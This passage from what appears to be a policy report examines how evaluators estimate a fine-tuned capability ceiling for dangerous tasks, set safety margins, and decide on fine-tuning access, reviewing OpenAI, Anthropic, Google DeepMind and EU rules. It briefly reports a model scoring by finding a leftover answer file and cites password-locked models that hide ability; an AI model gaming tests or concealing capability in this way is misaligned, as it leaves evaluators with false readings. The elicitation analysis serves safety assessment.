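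*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning could build new combinations when a model already had the component skills. When the model had instead memorised the combined task through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, turned this into a training method. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain may have come from the teacher, so the result doesn't prove that reinforcement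 learning alone added ability. The result still matters to testers, because an attacker could also write or buy a few dozen good solutions.

Two other results suggest that training can add new ability, but they rely on fewer attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32. *KARL* (2026) reports that search agents, after training, solved problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time would fail 16 attempts in a row 72% of the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of those problems.

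On this evidence, a model probably learns little if the tester trains it only on problems it already solves occasionally. It may learn considerably more if the tester adds a few demonstrations and moves on to harder problems.

### A ceiling for prompting and a ceiling for fine-tuning

If users can only write prompts, a ceiling that includes what the model learned from fine-tuning overstates what they can get it to do. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards for models that score 55% or higher. The model in the opening example scores 57% after fine-tuning, so the developer adds the safeguards, even though the best possible prompt would reach only 50%. This error is cautious, but it can delay a release or make the model refuse more legitimate work.

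If customers can fine-tune the model, the ceiling should include the 12 points gained from teaching, because customers can do the same training. A ceiling of 57% is then too low, since a customer who trained the model better on the same data could reach 62%, and one with better data might go higher.

A developer that offers both prompting and fine-tuning access therefore needs two estimates. For prompting, the better guide is the higher of two scores, one from a thorough prompt search and one from a short training run on little data. For fine-tuning, the developer should use as much training and data as the customers it worries about could plausibly obtain. The prompt search may miss the best prompt, and the short run may teach the model something new, but comparing their scores with the fine-tuning estimate shows how much of a high score depends on extensive training.

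### Where points go missing

Experiments have measured the effects of most causes of under-elicitation. The sizes below come from different models and tests, so they can't be added to get a total error.

| Cause | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable demonstrations | Imitating a stronger model's runs cost a small coding model 15 points on office tasks |
| Input format | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 still made more illegal chess moves when it received the game one move at a time |
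| Variation between runs | Repeated fine-tuning runs on a model told to answer wrongly differed by 19 points |
| Scaffold | Adapting the scaffold added 49 points on the office tasks, while several extra methods each added at most 4 points to gpt-oss's hacking score |
| Number of attempts | A single attempt by a trained model scored more than 40 points below 256 attempts by the original, in Yue and colleagues' tests |
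| Later methods | Revised training raised OLMoE's average score by 13 points |

The number of attempts has a large effect on scores and is easy to overlook. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning methods. With every one, the original model given 256 attempts scored more than 40 points higher than the fine-tuned model given one. An attacker who can check answers automatically could therefore do far better by making many attempts with the original model than the fine-tuned model's single-attempt score suggests.

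More training may not close this gap, because it can lower pass@256 while raising single-attempt accuracy. The tester should measure pass@k for both the original and the fine-tuned model and use the higher score for each number of attempts. This matters most for tasks such as hacking, where an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

Measuring the original model first also gives an early indication of what training might achieve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. If a model often solves a task within 256 attempts but still does poorly on single attempts after training, it probably has the ability, but training has not yet made it reliable.

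### What later methods have added

A ceiling that is accurate on the day of the test can be too low a year later. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviewed improvements that researchers had made to already trained models up to 2023. It expressed each gain as the multiple of training compute that would have had the same effect.

For instance, a model with 6 billion parameters answered mathematics questions by writing 100 solutions to each and letting a second model pick the best. It beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that had needed about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 26-fold.

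Most of the methods in the review improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and many as much as using more than 20 times. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which requires no fine-tuning, matched the effect of more than 26 times the compute on one set of language tests. Asking the model to reason step by step, which also requires no fine-tuning, matched the effect of more than 9 times the compute on many tests.

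When a method required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The review cites an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve a finished model than to train one from scratch.

These estimates are rough. The researchers took the numbers from other papers instead of running experiments, and those papers may have chosen tests that suited their methods. Fitting a simple curve gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test, and the researchers considered some of the figures from that method implausibly high. The review is more useful for showing that large gains were common than for predicting the size of any particular gain.

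Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a newer estimate in its 2025 analysis *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It compared models such as GPT-4o with versions trained to reason at length. The reasoning training improved performance by as much as multiplying the original training compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Current models already include this training, so an attacker can't get the same gain again. But someone who had set a ceiling for GPT-4o before reasoning training became common would have missed a gain of that size.

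To use these figures in a safety test, a developer has to convert them into points on that test. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 6 points to the score on a test of dangerous troubleshooting. A new method worth 5 times the compute would then add $6 \times \log_{10} 5 \approx 4.2$ points, and one worth 20 times would add 7.8. Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100 times would correspond to a gain of 0 to 12 points. The conversion assumes that the method helps as much on the dangerous task as it did on the published tests, which may not be true.

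### Five training runs and a threshold

In this invented example, a developer must add stronger safeguards if a model could score 60% or more on a dangerous task. The team fine-tunes the model five times and tests each version on the same 200 tasks. The scores are 41%, 44%, 46%, 47% and 52%.

The best run solved 104 of the 200 tasks. If the tasks are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

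or about 3.5 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is $52 + 1.645 \times 3.5$, or about 58%. This looks like good news because it is below the threshold.

Then someone on the team tries a better scaffold, which adds 4 points. The best estimate becomes 56%, still below 60%, but the upper limit rises to about 62%. The model now passes if the policy applies to the best estimate but fails if it applies to the upper limit. The developer should choose between the two before the test, when nobody knows which choice would allow the release.

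The interval covers random error from using 200 tasks instead of every similar task the team could have written. It also covers ordinary luck in the model's attempts at those tasks. (The 52% may be a little too high for that particular version, since it is the best of five.)

It doesn't cover a sixth training run that produces better weights. The five scores average 46%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If further runs followed a roughly normal distribution with the same mean and spread, the best of 100 would score about 56% on average, even without the scaffold. Some of the variation is measurement error, so 56% may overstate what those runs could achieve. But an attacker who can do 100 runs still has an advantage over a team that did five.

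The interval also doesn't account for missing training data, a poor input format or a method that nobody has invented yet. These would all tend to make the score too low, and testing on more tasks wouldn't correct that. With 20,000 tasks, the standard error would fall to about 0.35 points, but the team's estimate would still be 4 points too low if it hadn't tried the scaffold.

Even the sampling error may be larger than the formula gives. Suppose the 200 tasks consist of 40 groups of five near-identical problems, and the model always solves either all five problems in a group or none. The test then has only 40 independent results, so the standard error rises to 7.9 points and the upper limit to 65%, which is above the threshold even without a scaffold.

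The scoring rules can matter more than all of this. Suppose the model solved 20 of its 104 tasks by finding an answer file that the testers had left on the computer. Counting those as failures lowers the best score from 52% to 42%, a drop of almost three times the original standard error.

METR had a much larger problem of this kind in June 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A conventional interval around either number could hide this more than twentyfold difference. A tester should report the result under each reasonable scoring rule and explain which rule best reflects the real danger. Finding a leftover answer file doesn't show that a model can break into a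 computer, although it may show another skill that an attacker could use.

### Choosing a safety margin

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* suggests a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. With a threshold of 60% and a 10-point buffer, the developer would add safeguards at 50%. The measured errors range from a few points to almost fifty, so no single buffer fits every test, and a developer has to base the margin on how its own test might fail.

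When a test has a known omission, fixing the test is usually better than enlarging the margin. A team that suspects a scaffold would add about 4 points should build it and measure the gain. The margin should cover what the team can't reasonably test.

Learning curves can help estimate how much more training data would raise a score. Suppose training on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples gives scores of 40%, 46%, 49% and 50.5%. Each doubling of the data adds half as much as the one before. If that pattern continued forever, more data of the same kind would add another 1.5 points in total, so the team could add a 1.5-point margin for limited data. If the last doubling had added 6 points, the team would have no good reason to call the score a ceiling.

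However, a flat curve may not show the model's limit. Weak demonstrations can hold a model below its real ability no matter how many the team collects, and reinforcement learning stalls when every attempt fails, as it did for some of Qu's models. Before treating a flat curve as the limit, the team should change the training method as well as the amount of data, for example by adding a few complete solutions.

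Independent teams can reveal mistakes that repeated runs by one team would miss. Suppose four teams fine-tune the same model and get 46%, 49%, 50% and 58%. The highest score is the best available ceiling, but the 12-point range suggests that a fifth team might score higher. Agreement between teams is weaker evidence that the ceiling is accurate, because they may have read the same papers and made the same mistakes. The teams should choose their own prompts, training data and scaffolds before comparing results.

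A developer can also plant an ability in another model, for example by using the password-locked models, and measure how much of it a team fails to recover. If the password raises the model's score by 40 points and the team recovers 34 of them without it, the team has missed 6 points. The developer could use those 6 points as a starting point for the margin on similar tasks.

The planted test needs to be as hard as the real one. If nobody can demonstrate the real dangerous task, the team shouldn't have demonstrations in the planted test either. Otherwise the team will recover more of the planted ability than it could expect to recover of a real one.

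Developers also have to forecast what new methods will add. Eli and Joel began to develop such forecasts in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, partly for use in risk assessments. They describe the work as incomplete and say it contains a lot of guesswork. Such a forecast can help developers choose a margin, but it is too uncertain to justify a release that depends on the forecast being right to within a few points.

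### Testing again as methods improve

A developer that repeats the test can rely less on forecasts. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods, each with its own test. The margin then only has to cover the improvements expected before the developer can test again and respond.

Let $H$ be the upper limit from today's test, $r$ the points that new methods add each month, $t$ the number of months between tests, and $d$ the number of months the developer needs to act on a bad result. A simple estimate of the highest score before the developer can respond is

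$$H + r(t + d).$$

Suppose a weaker model than the one in the five-run example has an upper limit of 50% with every known scaffold, and new methods add half a point a month. The developer tests it every three months and needs one month to respond. Over those four months, the estimated limit rises to $50 + 0.5 \times 4 = 52\%$, well below the 60% threshold.

For a hosted model, the developer might respond by strengthening filters, ending fine-tuning for some customers, or withdrawing the model. These responses work because the developer still controls access. As Redwood Research points out, repeated testing depends on the software staying secure on the developer's servers. If someone steals the weights, the developer can no longer rely on repeated testing.

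Now suppose the developer releases the same model's weights and expects people to use them for three years. It can't withdraw the copies, so the margin has to cover all 36 months. At the same rate of improvement, the estimate becomes $50 + 0.5 \times 36 = 68\%$, which is above the threshold. The same test result can support a hosted release but not an open one. This calculation assumes a steady improvement of half a point a month, but a sudden improvement like reasoning training could use up the margin much sooner.

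Testing an open model again after release can't make the copies people have already downloaded any safer, but it can still warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

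## From the ceiling to a decision on fine-tuning access

Once a developer has a fine-tuned score, it has to decide whether customers may prompt the model, train it, or download it. The decision depends on four numbers:

- $T$ is the score at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.
- $P$ is the highest score the developer expects anyone to reach by prompting, with an allowance for prompts that its testers didn't find.
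- $F$ is the fine-tuned ceiling, from training at least as good as customers could manage.
- $m$ is the margin for whatever the test missed and for methods that will appear before the next test.

If training made the model worse, the developer should use $P$ for both scores, since customers can leave the model untrained.

### Three models and one threshold

Suppose that $T$ is 60% on a test of dangerous troubleshooting, and that $m$ is 6 points.

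| Model | $P$ | $F$ | $F + m$ | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 48% | 54% | Offer it | Offer it |
| B | 50% | 57% | 63% | Offer it | Refuse it, restrict it to approved customers, or add safeguards |
| C | 62% | 70% | 76% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards that still work after fine-tuning |

For Model A, $F + m < T$, so the developer doesn't expect any customer's training to bring the model up to the threshold. Fine-tuning can still cause lesser harm that capability thresholds aren't meant to catch. For instance, a customer could train away the model's refusals and use it to write fraudulent emails. OpenAI sets its thresholds for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

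For Model B, $P < T \le F + m$. Prompting stays below the threshold, but training might not.

For Model C, $P \ge T$, so every form of access needs safeguards. Safeguards that protect the prompted model may not be enough for fine-tuning, because a customer can train the model to stop refusing. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) warned that a model's safeguards might not pass testing by mock attackers if the company released the weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access.

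The decision on Model B is the hardest to justify. If $F$ is a ceiling on prompting, then an $F + m$ of 63% means that some prompt might also reach 63%. A developer that relies on the ceiling when it is low can't ignore it when it is high. To offer prompting without extra safeguards, the developer needs evidence that training taught the model the skill behind the gap between 50% and 57%.

A short training run can provide some evidence of whether the model already had the ability. If training on 16 examples brings the model to 49% and training on 20,000 brings it to 57%, the model probably learned something from the longer run. If 16 examples are enough to reach 56%, the model probably had the ability already, and a prompt might bring it out. The developer should then raise $P$ to at least 56%, and even a modest allowance for missed ability would put the model in the same position as Model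 C.

The rule applies to each danger separately. If a model is like Model A in biology and like Model B in hacking, the developer has to restrict fine-tuning as a whole, unless it can reliably keep hacking material out of customers' training data.

### Whom the evaluator has to match

When people can only prompt a model, the evaluator stands in for everyone who might write a prompt or copy a good one. When the weights are open, the evaluator stands in for the most capable group likely to train the model, and for anyone who later gets that group's version. Someone who steals the weights can also train the model and share the result, though fewer people are in a position to steal weights than to download open ones.

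A customer of a fine-tuning service is in between. The provider decides which training methods to offer, how much data a customer may upload and how long training may run. Let $G(S, D)$ be the best score that someone can reach with a set of training methods $S$ and a set of data $D$. If the service offers only some of the methods that exist, then for the same data

$$G(S_{\text{service}}, D) \;\le\; G(S_{\text{all}}, D).$$

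These limits let a provider justify a lower ceiling for its service than for open weights. But this comparison holds only if the customer and the evaluator have the same data, and a customer may have better data.

Suppose a developer trains a model on published protocols and scores 57% on a capability test with its own software, but only 52% through its commercial fine-tuning service. It might conclude that 52% is the ceiling for customers. Then a vaccine manufacturer uses the same limited service to train on 20,000 records of failed experiments, each with the cause its scientists eventually found. It scores 61%, despite the developer's better training methods, because the developer didn't have those records.

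Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic assessed whether a model could reach a threshold through "widely accessible" improvements, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. A test limited to these improvements can overlook the vaccine manufacturer, whose records are confidential. A fine-tuning service also changes what counts as widely accessible, because it supplies infrastructure that customers would otherwise have to build.

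CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used language models trained on genomes to design thousands of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 were viable. The work required fine-tuned models, expert researchers and a laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, but the study suggests that the most capable users of a fine-tuning service may know far more about their subject than the provider's testers do.

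The evaluator can hire such experts, buy data like theirs, or use learning curves to estimate what more data would add. If it can't do any of these, the provider can limit fine-tuning on sensitive subjects to customers it has approved. The provider should also test the model through the service itself to find out how well its limits on customers work. If it later loosens those limits, for example by adding reinforcement learning or raising the maximum upload from 10,000 examples to a million, it has to test again.

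### Products that customers can only prompt

A developer that only lets users prompt its model may not need a fine-tuned test. If a helpful-only version with the best available scaffold scores far below the threshold, and the developer has no reason to think the model is hiding an ability, then the prompted tests measure roughly what users can do. A fine-tuned test is extra protection in case the testers missed a more effective prompt.

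The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives another reason to worry less about hosted models. The developer can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing, and it will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. This argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology, because criminals may try a new hacking tool on a few small targets first, while a biological attack could come without warning.

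The risk of theft weakens the case for skipping the test, because anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic told testers to assume theft was possible.

To protect against theft, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires models that reach High capability to have security controls that meet a corresponding standard. If OpenAI judged Model B only by its prompted score of 50%, the model would fall below the threshold and wouldn't need those controls, but a thief could train it to 57% or more. Security decisions should therefore use the fine-tuned score even when customers can only prompt the model. The margin should also be larger than for a hosted service, since the developer can't take stolen weights back.

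### What OpenAI requires

The *Preparedness Framework* is the clearest current policy on fine-tuning access. Letting users fine-tune an existing model can require a new assessment, but the framework specifies fine-tuning as part of testing only for open-weight releases. A careful evaluator would also fine-tune a model before it is offered through a fine-tuning service, because testing has to match the expected access, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly require this.

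When OpenAI published this version, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). He was otherwise happy to see the update. His criticism is fair for models whose weights OpenAI keeps private, but not for open-weight models.

The missing requirement matters more because of a footnote in the framework. Under that footnote, if OpenAI has found that a model is below High, versions it fine-tunes from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable if the finding was based on a fine-tuned ceiling, but if it was based on prompting alone, OpenAI could fine-tune Model B past the threshold and have no automatic reason to check.

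In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements such as California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework commits OpenAI to using appropriate safety margins and choosing safeguards that suit how it releases a model. It also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. Opening a fine-tuning service is an obvious example of such a condition, but the framework's rules for assessing and mitigating risk don't mention fine-tuning.

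The announcement of the new document, by OpenAI (2026), describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of the company's approach.

### What Anthropic used to require

Anthropic's policy has moved in the opposite direction to the rule set out here, replacing specific instructions about elicitation with a general duty to argue that the risk is acceptable.

Under the first version, from 2023, testers were to spend 1% of training compute on elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute below each threshold. A year later Anthropic dropped both numbers and instead required testers to match the effort they expected from attackers and to forecast future improvements informally. In its account of that change, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and picking the best. It also admits that the evaluations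 in one area were never designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody had a method for confidently predicting one.

The May 2025 version contained the most direct link between a capability test and fine-tuning access in any of these policies:

- Testers had to do at least basic fine-tuning, to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from further fine-tuning, scaffolds and expert prompts.
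- The assessment had to leave room for the possibility that someone would modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it, in the months after the test.
- Anthropic had to consider the model for full testing again once six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic conceded in the same document that estimating the necessary room was very difficult. Still, the clause has the same structure as $F + m < T$, and customers' fine-tuning is one reason for $m$.

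Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer requires the company to fine-tune models during tests, and it no longer has a clause about fine-tuning products. Anthropic instead promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence about what its models can do and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks.

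The new policy covers fine-tuning indirectly. It recommends that developers of models able to help novices make known biological weapons give a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. A fine-tuning service is one of those products, so an honest argument would have to address it. Anthropic may well run the same tests as before, but outsiders can no longer point to a sentence requiring it to allow for fine-tuning. They have to judge whether a long argument took fine-tuning into account.

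### Google DeepMind and the EU code

In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 revision, the company replaced this schedule with a more flexible commitment to test regularly, and asked testers to equip models with suitable scaffolding and other augmentations, which could include fine-tuning. This instruction concerns what people are likely to build with the model in general, and doesn't make customers' access to fine-tuning a separate reason to test.

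The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about elicitation. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission (2025) says that providers of the most advanced models can rely on its safety chapter to comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix to that chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example. The elicitation has to match both the abilities of people likely to misuse the model and the way the provider expects customers to use it. For a company that sells fine-tuning, both requirements are reasons to test a fine-tuned version of the model.

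The code also asks providers to choose points during a model's life at which they will run lighter evaluations, and it mentions changes in user access as one way to define these points. A provider could therefore choose to run one when it opens a fine-tuning service, but it doesn't have to. METR (2025) has turned these duties into a template that companies can adapt, with fixed points for lighter and full evaluations and elicitation good enough to avoid underestimating a model.

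Of the three companies, only OpenAI explicitly treats new fine-tuning access as a possible reason to reassess a model. The EU code comes closest to requiring that the assessment include fine-tuning. A provider that followed both OpenAI's approach and the EU code would roughly satisfy the decision rule.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The rule compares a model with a fixed threshold. Developers sometimes argue that they should instead compare it with what attackers already have. If a freely available model is just as dangerous, refusing to let customers fine-tune a new one may protect nobody.

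Let $A$ be the best score that attackers can already reach with other models, including by fine-tuning them. Opening fine-tuning on the new model then raises the best score available to them by

$$\max(F, A) - \max(P, A).$$

For Model B, with $P$ at 50% and $F$ at 57%, the increase is 7 points if $A$ is 40%, 2 points if $A$ is 55%, and zero if $A$ is 58%. The absolute decision is the same in all three cases because $F + m$ is above the threshold.

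This comparison is fair only if the other models are fine-tuned too, and OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rivals of gpt-oss. That error was on the cautious side, but a developer could err in the other direction by comparing its own model as released with a rival it had fine-tuned.

Small increases can also add up until every developer has passed the threshold. Suppose the best available model scores 52%, and each of the next three releases is 3 points better than the last. Each company can truthfully say it added only 3 points, but the third model scores 61%. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology, prevents this. Anthropic's baseline for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

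Both companies still allow arguments based on marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must also judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that a careful developer who pauses alone may let the least careful ones set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the argument that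 a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) must both approve the Risk Report.

The argument about pausing is serious when applied to developing frontier models. It is weaker for fine-tuning access, because a company can refuse to let customers train its model and still sell the model, study it and keep up with competitors. A marginal-risk argument for allowing fine-tuning has to rest on the claim that attackers could get the same thing elsewhere.

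Whether access elsewhere will last also matters. Downloaded weights stay available, but a rival's fine-tuning service could close next month. A provider that opens its own service because of that rival can close it if the rival's closes, but it can't withdraw weights it released for the same reason.

CSIS recommends a comparison with everything an actor already has, including expertise, equipment and other software. It mentions a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed several stages of the work, though this is weak evidence about today's considerably stronger models. A seven-point difference on a written test may therefore mean a much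 smaller difference in what people can make. That is a reason to set the threshold carefully, whether the rule is absolute or marginal.

### What it costs to refuse

Refusing fine-tuning access also harms people, most of whom will never appear in a risk report. Any laboratory would benefit from a model trained to find faulty protocol steps, but that training is similar to the training that worries evaluators of biological risk. Network defenders likewise want models that find security flaws. CSIS warns against restricting such models so tightly that attackers get good tools before defenders do.

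A rough calculation helps in comparing the options for Model B. Suppose that 10,000 customers would each gain \$50,000 a year from fine-tuning it, \$500 million in all, and that the disaster the threshold is meant to prevent would cost \$200 billion. On these invented numbers, refusing everyone is worth it only if open fine-tuning would raise the yearly probability of the disaster by more than

$$\frac{0.5}{200} = 0.25\%.$$

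Suppose that checking customers' identities and purposes would turn away a tenth of the demand. This would cost \$50 million, so it is worth doing if it lowers the probability by more than 0.025 percentage points. Refusing the approved customers as well would cost another \$450 million, and would make sense only if they still raised the probability by more than 0.225 percentage points.

Nobody can estimate such probabilities to a fraction of a percentage point, and money is a poor measure of a disaster that kills thousands of people. But the calculation shows why restricting access is worth considering before a ban. A small reduction in the chance of disaster can justify the cost of the checks, while banning approved customers as well would require evidence that they are still dangerous.

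Both companies have accepted a version of this principle. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group aims to recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic preferred the temporary safeguard that changed the least for customers when the options were equally safe. The policy also allowed trusted users to have a version with weaker safeguards if user vetting, monitoring and incident response plans gave equivalent protection.

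Restricting access is also unfair to legitimate customers who can't easily prove who they are and why they want it. A large drug company can do this easily, but a new company or a researcher in a country with few established laboratories may not be able to, and might turn to an open model that nobody monitors. If enough customers do this, the provider loses their business and the chance to notice the rare dangerous customer.

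### Lowering the ceiling itself

A developer could avoid the choice if it built a model that stays below the threshold even after fine-tuning. Researchers have mainly tried two methods, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model and training the model to resist fine-tuning, and the first looks more promising so far.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain. The results described earlier are discouraging, because resistance came with severe damage to the model, and several hundred steps of further training can overcome one of the leading methods. A customer of a fine-tuning service could easily do that much training.

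Data filtering removes dangerous material before pre-training, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts about biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated ability. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after pre-training.

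The difference makes sense, because teaching a model something it never knew takes far more data than restoring knowledge that a developer has suppressed.

However, 300 million tokens is a demanding test mainly because of the text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this attack would need

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

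operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed could do that in about nine hours, at a cost of less than \$20 at two dollars an hour. Collecting the text would be harder. If a scientific paper is about 10,000 tokens long, 300 million tokens is the equivalent of 30,000 papers.

Filtering therefore suits a hosted fine-tuning service better than open weights. To restore the missing knowledge, a customer would have to upload a huge collection of virology material, which the provider could notice much more easily than a single demonstration. Someone with the weights could do the same training in private.

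Filtering has a more basic weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which is how a search tool would supply it. Suppose filtering lowers Model B's fine-tuned score from 57% to 51% without web access, so that $F + m$ falls to 57%, below the threshold. If customers will have web access and the score returns to 57% with it, filtering hasn't changed the decision. The developer has to measure $F$ on the filtered model with every tool that customers could connect to it.

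The evidence from gpt-oss, a much larger model, is also less encouraging, since halving some of its biology data seems to have made little difference. Halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it suggests that moderate filtering may leave a capable model with most of what it needs. Filtering is also likely to help less with hacking, where the danger comes largely from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

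A developer has to filter the data before pre-training, but it can't measure the fine-tuned ceiling until it has a model to fine-tune. If it learns only then that it has built Model B, filtering would mean repeating pre-training. For that model, it therefore has to choose between adding safeguards, limiting fine-tuning to approved customers and refusing fine-tuning access.

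## What providers have offered, and on what grounds

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, Microsoft lets only invited customers fine-tune GPT-5, and Thinking Machines lets anyone train open-weight models. Each company could have justified its decision with test results from a fine-tuned model, used as a ceiling on what prompting can achieve, but none cites such results in its announcements and guides for these services.

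### How OpenAI opened and closed its service

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023 with GPT-3.5, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) argued that a closed model is much closer in risk to an open one if customers can fine-tune it through an API, and that debates about regulating open and closed models should take this into account.

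A year after opening its fine-tuning service, OpenAI extended it to GPT-4o. Any paying developer could train the model for \$25 per million tokens, which is roughly the text of a hundred scientific papers. OpenAI promised automated safety tests and monitoring in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), but gave no estimate of how much a customer could improve the model's ability at a dangerous task.

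OpenAI did report how far customers had got with useful tasks. Cosine, a start-up, trained GPT-4o on examples of software engineers at work and used it to build a coding assistant. The assistant scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, which OpenAI called the state of the art. Cosine's own software accounts for some of that score, but the case is still a real counterpart to the hypothetical vaccine manufacturer, whose model passed the developer's score after training on the manufacturer's own data.

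OpenAI began to close the service in 2026. OpenAI lists three dates:

- On 7 May 2026, it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July, it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it stops accepting new training jobs from everyone else.

GPT-4.1, one of the last models that customers can fine-tune, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will have little more than a week to use the result, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, which shut down on 23 October 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

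OpenAI said it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because demand had fallen. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we’re seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." A customer posted other parts of the email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, and those don't mention safety either. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and a developer in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that it was short of computing power, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

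If OpenAI is right about prompting, closing the service removes little capability from customers whose prompts can achieve nearly everything that training would, because for them $P$ is close to $F$. But OpenAI was writing about ordinary commercial work, where the difficulty is often getting a model to keep to a format, and it offered no evidence about dangerous tasks.

OpenAI's choice of models for fine-tuning would also fit a safety rule, though falling demand would have led to the same choice, and OpenAI hasn't said that safety played any part. *Model optimization* lists GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, GPT-4o for training with images, and o4-mini. The newest of these date from April 2025, three months before OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A provider that followed the decision rule might well have stopped adding models at about the same point, because a model at High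 needs safeguards that still work after fine-tuning.

A company that closes a fine-tuning service for commercial reasons can reopen it on the same grounds. Under OpenAI's framework, new fine-tuning access can require a fresh assessment, but the company has not published a score that a future model would have to stay below to be offered for fine-tuning.

### GPT-5 by invitation at Microsoft

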